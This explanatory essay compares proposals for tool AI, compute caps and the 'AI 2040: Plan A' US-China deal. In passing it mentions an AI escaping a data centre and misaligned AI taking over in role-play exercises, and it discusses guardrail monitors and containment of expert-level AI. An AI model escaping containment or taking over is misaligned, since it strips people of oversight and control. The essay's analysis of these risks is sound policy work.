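In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a different arrangement, which he called "Comprehensive AI Services". He observed that researchers had based their picture of a superintelligent agent on an idealised model of human decision-makers, and suggested thinking of AI as a large collection of services instead. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services when people needed them. Together they could do everything people expect of an AGI, and even automate AI research, without any single system having broad abilities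 and goals of its own.

Drexler's model is a partial answer to Gwern, because some services can be agents with a small job and a deadline. Companies under commercial pressure to build agents therefore don't have to build one that does everything, though they still could. A commenter on *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build well-behaved AGI out of tools could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent. Drexler wrote that he took the importance of concerns about agents for granted. He showed how AI might become very capable without a dangerous agent, but didn't guarantee that nobody would build one.

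### What people propose now

#### "Keep the Future Human"

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, published a more detailed plan, "Keep the Future Human", in 2025. He uses "AGI" to mean *autonomous* general intelligence. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy (they act independently), high generality (they can do many kinds of task) and high intelligence (they do those tasks very well). He would bar developers from building full AGI, with all three properties, but let them build most other AI systems.

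| System | Autonomous? | General? | Highly capable? | How Aguirre would treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No | Very light rules |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Very light rules |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes | Very light rules |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Existing safety rules, no extra liability |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary liability |
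| "Oracle" that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary liability |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barred, unless its makers can show that it is safe and controllable |

He wants legislators to start with liability law because they can change it faster than they can set up a regulator. The makers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Each company involved could be liable for the whole amount, and executives might face criminal charges. A company could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

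Aguirre would also cap computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from their 2025 level, they would reach the training cap in about 2027, so the cap might not have stopped any of the general agents that companies released in 2026. Aguirre concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it probably won't prevent AGI that could seriously disrupt society. The cap is mainly his defence against superintelligence, so liability and licensing would have to hold back AGI.

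Aguirre thinks people would give up little by keeping AI narrow. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he points out that society has barely begun to use the AI it already has, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those for recognising speech or making scientific predictions, are fairly narrow. In nuclear physics, for example, an AI that helps the existing physicists would be enough. He admits that a cure for every disease would take longer this way, and calls that "a real cost".

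Developers could also combine several components into a broad and capable system, as long as people could follow what it was doing and no single component came close to AGI. If a system acts alone, Aguirre wants an engineering guarantee, with a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can prove such things about short programs. Aguirre hopes AI will help them do it for much longer ones, and calls the project very ambitious.

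He acknowledges that tools could help people make chemical weapons, impersonate others or produce addictive content tailored to one person, and he expects many people to lose their jobs over a period of years. Users can strip the safeguards out of any model they can download, so he would also restrict the release of powerful models. When asked whether society could manage all this, he answers "maybe". He has since written a series of essays, "A Better Path for AI". In a May 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he again recommends purpose-built tools under human control.

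#### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and his colleagues proposed a tool called "Scientist AI" in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025). It would be as general as possible, but it would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions. Neither part would have goals or learn to please its users.

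The design depends on keeping every plausible theory in play. To estimate whether an action would do harm, the system would weight each theory by how likely it is, given the evidence:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm | action, theory).

As an invented example, suppose one theory has a 95 percent chance of being right and gives an action a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. A rival theory has the remaining 5 percent and gives the action a 40 percent chance of causing harm. Weighting each estimate by its theory's chance of being right puts the overall risk at about 2.1 percent. If the permitted risk were 1 percent, a system that used only the likelier theory would call the action safe, while one that weighed both would stop it. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that weighs theories in this way and blocks an agent's dangerous actions.

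Proposing a guardrail means accepting part of Gwern's case, that somebody will build agents anyway. The guardrail is also only as good as its estimates. No computer can list every theory about the world, so developers would have to approximate the sum with a neural network, which could be wrong in ways nobody noticed. A user could also ask an accurate forecaster which of a thousand plans would make the most money, carry out that plan and ask again. Together, the user and the forecaster would work much like an agent, even though the forecaster would still have no goals.

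#### The Foresight Institute's pathway to 2035

*AI Pathways*, published in August 2025 by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, describes two scenarios that run to 2035. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed up research without replacing human judgment. The other pathway, "d/acc", is about decentralised and defensive technology. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, interviewing researchers and revising their drafts in response to comments. The Foresight Institute presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

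The scenario describes what would happen if developers chose to scale up tools instead of agents, but leaves open why they would choose that when agents are worth more money. The tools still take over some people's work. One response in the scenario is a set of national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens, though poverty remains a problem.

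According to Petrini and Erkers, nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". This surprised a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, because only one of 39 votes in a survey he had run there had gone to banning AI agents. A member of the project replied to him under Foresight Institute's announcement that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted very differently to the idea of being locked into it forever. They liked it because it keeps open the option of developing AGI later, after society has got used to the tools and prepared better.

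Aguirre similarly argues that if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can wait until someone can build it safely. So many supporters of tool AI see it as something to use during a delay in building AGI, rather than as an alternative to the delay. Foresight consulted Aguirre, among others, so the two projects aren't independent.

Foresight also worked with Metaculus on questions about milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters. The competition ended in November 2025, but forecasters can keep updating their answers until 2030, so the questions will test only the first half of a story that ends in 2035. The forecasts can show whether the milestones are likely, but not whether reaching them would make anyone safer.

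### What would medicine lose?

Drug discovery is a good test case, because supporters of AGI often promise cures and supporters of narrow tools think those tools can deliver many of the same cures. In a simple example from Gwern, researchers train a model on chemical structures, each labelled by whether it proved to be a useful drug. The model then sorts new structures into promising and unpromising ones, and doctors decide which to test on patients.

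Narrow AI has already helped scientists find a potential antibiotic. In 2020 a team at MIT led by James Collins trained a neural network on data showing which of about 2,300 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network couldn't read papers or book a laboratory, but it identified a compound, once investigated for diabetes, that no one had recognised as an antibiotic. The compound, which the team named halicin, cured mice of infections that resist many existing drugs.

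A general agent could do much more of the project. It could read the literature, choose which protein a drug should act on, order compounds, direct laboratory robots, and use each result to pick the next experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug takes 12 years: two to find a promising molecule, three for laboratory and animal tests, and seven for human trials and approval. A specialised model that cuts the search to six months reduces the total to 10.5 years. An agent that also cuts the three years of testing to one reduces it to 8.5. Neither does much to shorten the seven years of trials and approval, because doctors still have to give people the drug and wait for the results.

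The agent's bigger advantage may be in choosing better drug targets. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because the drug acts on its target as intended but the patient doesn't get better. A screening model can't help much with that, because its users choose the target before they run it. If a system could use genetics, patient records and past failures to raise the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines.

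This gain requires breadth, but not much autonomy. Under Aguirre's rules, a general system that only answers questions could suggest the target, a specialised model could screen the molecules, and a narrow agent could run the robots, with people making the decisions between these steps. Each handover would slow the work somewhat, and medicine would lose some of the learning that Gwern expects when one system runs every experiment. These losses are modest in a field where people already wait years for trial results. They would be much greater in defending computer networks, where an attacker's software may act before a person can approve a response.

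However, the people in this arrangement are easy to replace with a short program that passes each component's output to the next. The permitted parts would then form something close to the prohibited system. The program would play the same role as Karnofsky's single instruction, but at the scale of a laboratory.

Stopping at specialised models also leaves some dangers in place. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the part of their drug-design software that steered it away from toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 of them, including the nerve agent VX. The software was narrow and could not act. Aguirre allows for such cases, and would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

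### General models became agents anyway

For a few years Karnofsky's prediction seemed right. The chatbots that appeared from 2022 had very broad knowledge, but they mostly just answered questions. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that this was partly by design but largely because they weren't yet competent enough for anyone to trust them with complicated actions.

Small improvements in reliability can change that quickly. Aguirre calculates that a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task about half the time (0.97²⁰ = 0.54). At 99.5 percent, it completes the task nine times in ten. That improvement of 2.5 percentage points is the difference between an assistant that needs constant supervision and an agent that people can mostly leave alone.

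Something like this happened to programming tools. In the last days of 2025, some technology commentators decided that AGI had arrived, after updates to Anthropic's Claude Code let it finish complex programming tasks far more reliably and with much less supervision. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) explains that the updates caused excitement because the same general system could do almost any kind of work on a computer, and that they would have been unremarkable in a tool that only helped programmers. AI companies now sell general models to millions of people as personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things.

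General models have also caught up in subjects where specialised systems used to lead. In 2024 Google DeepMind combined two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a model that companies also use for ordinary office work. In "Hall of Mirrors", only the quarantined Siren could have helped find such a proof.

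Biologists still use specialised systems such as AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's cars run on software that can only drive. Specialised systems seem to do best where the data are unlike text, or where a mistake can kill someone and the maker has to prove that the system is safe. Elsewhere, a general model has an advantage because its developer can sell it to every industry at once. Aguirre adds that companies will pay far more for a system that replaces an employee than for one that makes the employee more productive. He considers replacing workers the real commercial reason for building AGI, and it is also a reason to expect companies to resist a limit on AGI.

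This shows that developers didn't stop at tools when they had the choice, as Gwern predicted. It doesn't prove that tools can't deliver the benefits. A ban in 2026 would mean withdrawing products that people have paid for and reorganised their work around, whereas keeping AI in tool mode in 2012 meant declining to build something that didn't exist.

### Is "narrow or AGI" the right choice?

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the same history, because AI has become extremely broad and hasn't tried to take over. People in 2012 wouldn't have called a system narrow if it could write poetry, diagnose a rash and repair a database. They argue that a choice between safe narrow AI and deadly AGI therefore leaves out most of what has actually been built.

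They are right about the division. Breadth alone has turned out to be fairly safe, and narrow systems can be dangerous, as the toxic molecules show. Aguirre's three properties describe the risk better than a single line between narrow and general. But all three come in degrees, and it is hard to say how much of each is too much. Claude Fable 5.2, with its eight-day operating system project, is plainly general and highly autonomous, but its abilities are uneven, and honest experts could disagree in court about whether it is "highly intelligent".

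The absence of a takeover so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Aguirre expects the worst danger only when all three properties are high together, and METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their capabilities were limited. On either view, broad systems would have been fairly safe up to now, so their record can't show that they will stay safe once they are more capable and act alone for longer.

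Aguirre thought society could probably manage AI tools as long as they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. Companies have since gone well past that level. To follow his plan now, governments would have to take existing systems away from their users, or set a new limit at the level of 2026 systems and explain why they would keep to it when they hadn't kept to the last one.

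## How does "AI 2040: Plan A" make a ten-year delay believable?

A cap on AI lasts only as long as rival governments have reasons to keep to it. "AI 2040: Plan A" probably gives the most detailed account of what those reasons might be. It follows the world year by year to 2040 and has more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as inspecting data centres. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the plan is basically an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. According to Lawfare, the authors call their method "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by working out in detail how it would go in practice.

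### From an election to a deal

In the scenario, the AI of 2027 and 2028 is much like the AI of 2026, but more capable. Companies get richer, some jobs start to change, and AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. Superintelligence is on course to arrive in 2030.

In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo describes the new president's options. Under Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the government slows them down, but only by the few months that America's lead over China allows. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to gain more time, and Plan S shuts AI development down. Plan A is a deal with China under which both countries develop AI slowly. The two countries also negotiate in the short versions of Plans B, C and D, but the talks fail because the United States won't let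 China verify American compliance.

The deal in Plan A has four principles. Nobody may start an intelligence explosion. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Companies and countries that are behind are allowed to catch up. Finally, progress has to be reversible. Otherwise, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns, a race after a failed deal could go faster than if there had been no deal. Each side therefore puts its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a war. The Americans build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada.

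Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. Astral Codex Ten, whose author Scott Alexander wrote a small part of the scenario, sets out three steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence. The governments tell these firms to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors.
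2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers set all this up. Existing data centres keep serving customers but can no longer do large training runs.

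### A rising cap, then a halt

In the early 2030s the same companies resume training, under a capability cap that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Regulators try to make most of the improvement come from more chips rather than better methods, because methods, unlike chips, leak to secret projects, according to a reply in *Additional research for Plan A*. The new models are available worldwide. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres and a share of the wealth.

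The scenario mainly delays the last stage of AI development, in which AI goes from expert to superhuman. Life during this slowdown would still feel extremely fast. The economy grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and governments agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest.

In the mid-2030s, the two governments halt AI development once AI matches the best human experts in every field. Safety during the halt depends mostly on containment and monitoring, which the authors don't expect to work on a superintelligence. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, and around 2040 people become confident that they have solved it. They give aligned AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders continue to make policy. An intelligence explosion follows.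 Alexander says it follows so soon only for the sake of the story, and that if the aligned AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long.

The ten years therefore consist of a short pause, several years of very rapid progress under a cap, and a halt of about five years.

### Who has to behave realistically?

In Alexander's words, America is wise "by narrative fiat". Its government makes only good decisions because the authors say so. Everyone else has to follow their own incentives, and will undermine America if it pays. (In practice it is hard to tell forecast from recommendation, as Richard Ngo complained.)

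Because of this rule, "AI 2040: Plan A" must explain why China would sign. It argues that Chinese leaders share many American worries about AI and also worry that they are losing. A deal that holds both countries to the same level of AI would improve China's position, even though the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout.

*AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that America wants the deal so that it can concentrate on whether the deal would work, which is a reasonable way to examine a plan. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a stress test can't simply assume the political change that the policy needs. That objection is fair if anyone offers the scenario as evidence that a ten-year delay will happen, but it matters less if the question is what would follow from a serious attempt.

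In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, American politicians have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is therefore China policy. One reader commented that this assumes a lot, and thinks most politicians treat AI policy and China policy as unrelated subjects. If voters came to hate AI companies, they might elect the candidate with the simplest answer, which might be for the government to take the companies over. Public anger could lead to drastic action, as with the US ban on alcohol, without leading to anything like Plan A.

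"AI 2040: Plan A" also applies its rule unevenly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the scenario gives the American president, Congress and company heads separate interests but treats China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich might weaken the officials who have to approve it. Someone replied that the alternative for those officials is to lose the race, and perhaps their power or their lives. That would be a strong incentive only if the officials believed it, and the same person said they currently see AI as just an important economic and military technology.

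Kokotajlo's team has some evidence from about 100 role-playing exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Presidents who had lost control of the situation often changed their minds suddenly, for instance after an AI escaped from a data centre, and cooperated to shut AI down, but usually too late. About ten of the exercises began with the United States and China already informally agreed on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. They can't show how likely such an agreement is, because the organisers supplied it at the start. People playing presidents also lose nothing by signing an agreement.

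### Why not go slower?

"AI 2040: Plan A" argues that going too slowly is also dangerous, for four reasons that Alexander lists, so a fifty-year delay would not necessarily be better than a ten-year one.

The biggest risk is that the deal might collapse. START and its successor New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments spent fifty years doing little, they would probably end up back in a race.

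The second reason is the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors can't find. In a branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the research compute. A commenter asked why the project would need more than a decade to finish what the leading companies had been about to do in a year, and one of the authors said this shortage was the main reason. But even a small project would finish eventually, so hidden chips limit how long everyone else can wait.

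Training also takes less computing power over time, so a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may one day need only a university department's computers. Inspectors could then no longer find every dangerous project, and Alexander thinks that preventing this entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

Finally, other disasters may happen during the delay. Besides nuclear war and engineered pandemics, Alexander mentions "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, against which other living things might have no defence), falling birth rates and worsening politics. He says that AI risk falls during a delay while these other risks rise, until eventually people have waited too long. The delay should end when another year would add more risk from other disasters than that year's research would remove.

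As an example with invented numbers, suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, that research halves this risk every three years, and that each year of waiting carries a 2 percent risk of some other catastrophe. The chance of getting through after *t* years is then

0.98^*t* × (1 − 0.5 × 2^(−*t*/3)),

which is highest after about eight years, at 78 percent. If waiting costs only 1 percent a year, the best delay is about eleven years. The answer depends heavily on how fast alignment research goes, which nobody knows, so ten years is a defensible guess and not much more. Alexander says that the authors treat it as provisional. Kokotajlo adds that he might come to prefer something like a full shutdown if he became convinced that deals could last for decades.

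### How likely do the authors think it is?

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3 to 15 percent, and that they give such a deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Using the 5 to 20 percent range, the chance that a deal happens and lasts a decade without serious impairment is only about 3 to 10 percent.

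Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The failure he considers most likely is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the early years when they have little experience. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

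These estimates are hard to fit together. Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people, and that a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than having no deal. If half of failed deals ended in catastrophe, a 48 percent chance of failure would by itself mean a 24 percent chance of catastrophe. For the overall chance to be only 15 percent, many of the failures would have to be mild, or come late enough for the extra research to have helped. Otherwise, 15 percent must be the chance of catastrophe if the deal holds.

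Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about one important step and now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. Chinese leaders would take an American offer more seriously if America had already accepted some of the burden, and the safety benefits would start at once. China would catch up slightly in the meantime, but he thinks that is worth it.

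Kokotajlo's own forecast makes this revision urgent, because it implies an even chance that the deal in his scenario comes too late. The deal begins in 2029, a year before the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. But in the July interview he gave a 50 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

### Is it worth planning for an unlikely world?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research. At first, the plan seemed unrealistic to Hobbhahn because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the problem was just very hard and that this was the best plan anyone had.

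His second thought is reasonable, because a low probability is a much bigger problem for a forecast than for a recommendation. A recommendation should be judged by how much people can achieve by working on it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent without the deal and 15 percent with it. If the deal has a 5 percent chance of happening, the overall risk is about 48 percent. If years of work raise that chance to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 43 percent. The deal would still probably never happen, but the work would prevent a catastrophe in about one future out of 19.

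The benefit would be smaller if the deal were partly just a sign that governments were sensible, and it could be negative if a half-finished version did harm. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors named in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, thinks the plan would still help if it were carried out badly or only in part, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves.

The exercises suggest that a partial Plan A can use up the years of delay and gain very little from them, depending on which parts survive. In one exercise, the players limited compute without requiring companies to publish their research. They cut compute so far that few people could work with advanced AI, and alignment research made little progress for several years. A new American government then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something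 like this happened about twice.

Alexander argues that the plan is still worth writing because governments make large changes in a crisis, and then choose from whatever plans are available. Kokotajlo adds that people in Washington know what is politically possible now, but are poor at predicting what will be possible after a few more years of AI-driven change. That is a good reason to have a plan ready, and also a reason to have several, since nobody can know in advance which one will suit a crisis. Tyler John, who is working on verification technology, told Hobbhahn that he still wanted "more nimble plans".

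### Can anyone hold AI at expert level for years?

A LessWrong commenter found it hard to believe that, in a world with millions of human-level AI systems and no secret methods, people could still decide ten years later whether to hand over power. The commenter compared the scenario to science fiction that delays the superintelligent takeover to make room for more human-sized plot twists.

One author answered that the halt doesn't have to happen at exactly that level or last that long. If alignment takes more years, the halt continues. If people can't contain expert-level AI, they should stop at a lower level that they can contain. The commenter replied that this might mean going back to before 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason step by step.

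This answer supports the principle behind the plan, but the plan itself may still fail. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own. His hope depends on something like a billion AIs doing research and thinking 100 times as fast as people. The plan therefore needs AI that is strong enough to solve alignment but weak enough to contain. Kokotajlo calls this level of capability a "sweet spot", and nobody has shown that it exists.

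Regulators would also have to stop companies from finding better methods, which are much harder to count than chips. Another commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a method that supposedly only makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method has also made the AI more capable, but the American agency responsible has only 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined out of concern that an offshore data centre is harming fish. Companies in Europe and America copy the method before the agency's talks with the Indian regulator make progress. The commenter concluded that this kind of regulation would slow the discovery of new methods by at most a factor of two.

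If that is right, the five-year halt is doubtful. Doubling Tom Davidson's estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence would add less than a year. Limits on compute for research would add more, but they would have to account for most of the delay. Compulsory publication was meant to help by making research less profitable, but Romeo Dean, a co-author of Plan A, has since accepted that regulators will have to provide the main part of the slowdown in methods. This doubt threatens Plan A's ten-year delay more than any other.

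### What if superintelligence is not near, or not so powerful?

Many critics reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence soon. If it isn't coming soon, there would be no reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay. Mowshowitz calls this the loudest objection and gives the example of the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the whole scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to start.

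Lee gives a slightly different reason, however. He describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence "implies near-omnipotence" and people like him, who don't. The two sides would disagree about what a superintelligence could do even if they agreed on when it would arrive.

Mowshowitz replies that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose Plan A, but that they are wrong about the timing. Alexander concedes that if AI were going to produce only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he would be wrong about everything. The acceleration during 2026 supports both writers on timing, but it is weaker evidence against Lee, because an AI can prove theorems without being able to outwit an army or rebuild an economy in a few years.

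Lee's view would also weaken the deal. In the scenario, China signs mainly because losing the race would be a disaster. If the winner gained only a large commercial and military advantage, Chinese leaders might prefer to keep competing, as they do in other industries. The plan therefore needs a short timeline, and it also needs governments on both sides to believe that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful.

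### Does the plan fix too much in advance?

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, objects instead that Plan A is a step-by-step guide that "bakes in too much", whereas governments normally write strategies that keep their options open. He would rather rely on trial and error, except for a few narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He also points out that if developers had paused at GPT-2, in 2019, we would understand AI far less than we do now.

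*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan allows much more trial and error than a race does. Researchers would get ten extra years to experiment before superintelligence, and outsiders could see the results. The AI Futures Project agrees about GPT-2, which is why it wants AI to keep improving until it is about as capable as people can control. It compares its work to the plans for the Normandy landings, which soon went out of date but were still essential to the Allies. Another reply, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, adds that the plan deliberately fixes very little about international regulation beyond research transparency and countries' ability to destroy each other's data centres, leaving governments to handle everything else case by case.

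Both sides have a point, because the plan leaves a lot of freedom once the deal begins, but starting the deal requires a huge change. One commenter observed that compulsory transparency is such a large step that Krier could fairly call it too much to decide in advance. It would also be hard to undo, since a company can't make a published method secret again.

The authors disagree about how much of this is necessary. Kokotajlo pushed for total transparency because he doesn't trust ordinary auditors. Some of his colleagues thought it would be nice to have, but that normal auditing would probably be enough. In the comments under the reply to Krier, one author wrote that the plan could work with a weaker version of transparency. Kokotajlo thinks total transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen, so if governments try Plan A, they will probably try the weaker version first.

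## Which limits would make AI safer, and for how long?

AI improves through more chips and better methods, so a cap can apply to either. "AI 2040: Plan A" restricts methods and lets the number of chips grow. Tom Davidson, who now works at the research group Forethought, leans towards first freezing the supply of chips while methods improve slowly. Nate Soares of MIRI favours Plan S, a full shutdown in which nobody trains new models.

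Capping only chips or only better methods would still allow a lot of progress. At the growth rates that Bengio and colleagues estimate, chips account for 47 to 70 percent of the growth, measured in powers of ten, and better methods account for the rest. A cap on chips would probably slow AI by more than the chips' share, because researchers also need chips to test new methods. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing.

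### Dry tinder

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson objects to Plan A because of what happens if it fails. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piling up while people hold back a fire. Under the plan, methods barely improve from about 2030, but compute grows roughly fivefold a year until 2034 and more slowly after that. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much compute as at the start, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. If the deal then collapses, the race resumes with all of those chips.

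Davidson takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of *C*,

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ *C*).

With 100 times the compute, the explosion runs 5², or 25, times faster, so one that would have lasted a year takes about two weeks. With 10,000 times the compute, it runs 5⁴, or about 600, times faster and takes about 14 hours. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a lower figure to Lawfare, about three times faster for each tenfold rise in compute. At that rate, the same explosion would take six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040.

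These numbers are probably too extreme, because some steps take time however many chips there are. If 30 days of the original year were spent waiting for results that nobody could speed up, the explosion would still last at least 30 days. But even in 30 days, a legislature is unlikely to do much.

Unused methods would also make a breakdown of Plan A's deal more dangerous. Under the plan, companies may study new methods but have to publish them, and an international body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once. Meanwhile, more and more countries and companies acquire enough chips for an intelligence explosion of their own. The accumulated methods and chips also make the deal less stable, because anyone who suspects a rival of preparing to win in a week has a reason to go first.

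How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects a chip shortage to prevent an explosion altogether, Plan A might create the danger it is meant to prevent.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 60 percent of deals fail, and that a deal that lasts cuts the risk of catastrophe to a fifth of what it would be with no deal. Then a deal does harm overall only if its failure leaves the risk more than about 1.5 times as high as with no deal. Someone who puts the no-deal risk at 10 percent should oppose Plan A if they think a failed deal would raise it above about 15 percent. If they put the no-deal risk above 65 percent, the deal lowers the overall risk even if its failure would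 make catastrophe certain.

A race that began in 2033 would also start with three more years of alignment research than one that began in 2030, and it need not run at the maximum possible speed. No one knows whether that would make up for a 25-fold acceleration.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem, partly because Davidson had raised it after reading a draft. Its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's new data centres are within the other's reach, and their chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China catches the United States cheating, it stops the messages and destroys the data centres, and the United States can do the same to China. Both countries would then have roughly the chips they had when the deal began.

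Davidson doubts that inspections would catch cheating fast enough. If inspectors need several days to notice it, the intelligence explosion may already be over, or the cheater may have copied its new models and methods to somewhere safe. The cheater could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system. Davidson suggests training AI everywhere to refuse such work, but the people who maintain the system need to look for the same weaknesses.

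A cheater might also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to defend the buildings. More participants would make enforcement harder still. If Europe caught up and built some of its data centres within America's reach and others within China's, the United States could no longer destroy them all and would have to rely on China, its main rival, to destroy the rest.

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the data centres would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from striking, but Plan A requires a government to strike even though it expects retaliation. If the United States cheated, China could either join a race in which both countries keep their data centres, or strike and lose its own as well.

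Striking would also weaken China's position in a later race. In the scenario's 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 percent. But each country also keeps chips in "cold storage", where the other can't destroy them, and China has only 8 percent of that compute while the United States has 80 percent. If each country destroyed the other's unprotected chips, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

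Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because chip factories and robots would soon build replacements. By the late 2030s, these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against demolishing most of the economy would be far greater.

His possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm would then cause an economic disaster. With a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is nearly 10 percent.

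In reply to Lawfare, Kokotajlo says that the arrangement is a fail-safe and that Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk. He imagines an open breakdown, perhaps after a conflict over Taiwan, in which both countries stop being transparent and each fears that the other is racing. Without kill switches, they might then fire missiles at each other's data centres. Kill switches would let them disable the data centres with less danger of a world war. If the switches failed, China could easily seize the American data centres in Mongolia, so the owners would probably wreck them first.

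This is a good answer for an open breakdown, because the owners do much of the destruction themselves. It is much less convincing for secret cheating, where the owner wants to keep the chips running and the other side isn't sure that anything has happened. A reader who replied to Forethought thought that good enough verification of what chips are doing would solve most of these problems. It would certainly help with detection, but even a president who knew exactly what had happened would have to give an order that could lead to their own country losing most of its industry.

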